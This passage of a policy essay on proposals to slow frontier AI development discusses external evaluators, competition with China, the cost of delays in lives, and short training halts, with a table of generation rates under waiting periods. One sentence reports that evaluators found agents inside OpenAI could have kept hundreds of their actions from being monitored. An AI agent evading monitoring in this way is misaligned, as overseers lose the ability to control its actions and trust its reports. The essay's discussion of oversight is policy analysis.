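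Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November. OpenAI was still "actively finalizing contracts" in October, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which reprints a CNBC report. OpenAI had just fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Evaluators learn a lot from staff, however, and Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

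Funding is another problem, since most evaluators are small non-profits and nobody has settled who should pay them. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If that figure is right, Accenture has a lot of money to lose by upsetting Anthropic.

The evaluators have found problems that the companies might otherwise have missed or kept quiet. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that agents inside OpenAI could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

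METR's November report on the speed of development at Anthropic came from a separate project. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the company's removal of much of the evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement that details of what caused the speed-up were commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is fair, but it applies to almost anything an evaluator might learn about pace. An agency could see the evidence in confidence, but the public would still have to trust the agency.

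At the White House on 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the Accord on Super Intelligence, which encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Nvidia and Meta signed the accord too, although Huang and Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown. Signing did not conflict with that position, because the accord is voluntary and sets no limit on training.

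The enforcement objection now has detailed answers, but almost none of them are binding. That could change after the Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, though any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### China

Schmidt said in 2023 that a pause would simply benefit China. Amodei's own figures make this objection hard to dismiss. He wrote in November that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers continued at full speed, a six-week delay by all the American companies would use up between about a ninth and a quarter of that lead. In September he hoped to gain an "extra year or two", and a delay that long would use up all of it.

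He proposes two ways around this. One is to lengthen the lead through tighter controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The other is an agreement with China. Slowing down may also shrink the lead by less than the arithmetic suggests, because a follower that learns partly from American models will have less to learn when those models improve more slowly. Nobody knows how much of China's progress comes from learning this way.

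The two plans hinder each other. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", in a passage that Alberto quotes. The charge is partly fair. Amodei wants China to accept limits while the United States keeps it short of chips, so by signing an agreement the Chinese government would help preserve an American lead.

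But the proposal aims at more than containment, since its first two steps would bind American companies even if China refused to take part. The Chinese government also has reasons to fear a swarm of agents that nobody controls. After the two presidents met in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. The hotline could help contain an accident, but it wouldn't limit AI training. The objection about China therefore still holds, as it did in 2023, against any slowdown long enough for China to catch up.

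### What would a slowdown cost?

Ng and LeCun objected that a pause would withhold benefits, and Amodei feels this concern more strongly than most. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a delay in 2026 would withhold greater benefits than one in 2023 would have.

Suppose a year's slowdown delays every benefit by a year, and better AI would have prevented a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths in that year. The delay then leads to 6 million deaths. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the slowdown still saves more lives than are lost, on average, if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.07 percentage points. If the risk is Hinton's 10%, the slowdown would need to reduce it only to about 9.9%. Ng put the risk at 1 in 10 million, so by his estimate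 removing it completely would save about 800 lives on average, far fewer than the 6 million lost to the delay.

This calculation is crude because it leaves out future generations and the smaller disasters that a slowdown might prevent. It probably also overstates the lost benefits, since existing models would stay in use and some progress would continue. Still, it shows why better drafting could not have persuaded Ng. The objection about lost benefits holds for anyone who shares his estimate of the danger but is weak for anyone who shares Hinton's.

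The ban proposed in October 2025 is harder to assess in this way because it has no end date. If curing the worst diseases requires superintelligence, patients lose more with every year that scientists fail to agree, but if specialised systems well below that level are enough, the ban would do patients very little harm.

### Eleven days and six weeks

Ng thought six months too short to matter. The halts that companies have made were much shorter. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after the research model reached the internet, and resumed eleven days later, on 1 October. Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if the company had not made enough progress on safety.

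If computing power grows fivefold a year, as assumed earlier, it grows only about 20% in six weeks, so these halts create almost no overhang. They may not slow the industry much either. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian press report *Страх от загуба на контрол*, before putting further general releases of frontier models on hold.

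A short halt can be useful when a company has a specific task for it. OpenAI used its eleven days to find and fix particular flaws. Anthropic is using its delay to protect the new model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment, and has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. But Amodei calls these measures experiments, so Anthropic can abandon them. In September, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) noted that the company was preparing to sell shares publicly while its chief executive called for restraint. Anthropic went ahead with the sale in November.

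By contrast, the effect of the waiting period before a new model helps build its successor depends on how fast development is going. The table gives the maximum number of generations per year if work on each model can start only once the previous one is allowed to help.

| Time to build one generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
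| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

When a generation of AI systems takes half a year to build, a 90-day wait before the next one slows the pace by only about a third, and by less in practice because people and older models could keep working in the meantime. If AI systems could build a successor in ten days, the same wait would cut the pace by about nine tenths. The wait would therefore slow development little now and most in the runaway case that Amodei fears.

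Anthropic's own, much weaker rule keeps a new frontier model out of research on future models for 14 days, which would still allow about 15 generations a year in the fastest case. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, relays Reuters' observation that this is far shorter than the wait Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone. A company that waited 90 days while its rivals did not would fall behind, so one would expect this gap in the kind of race the 2023 letter described.
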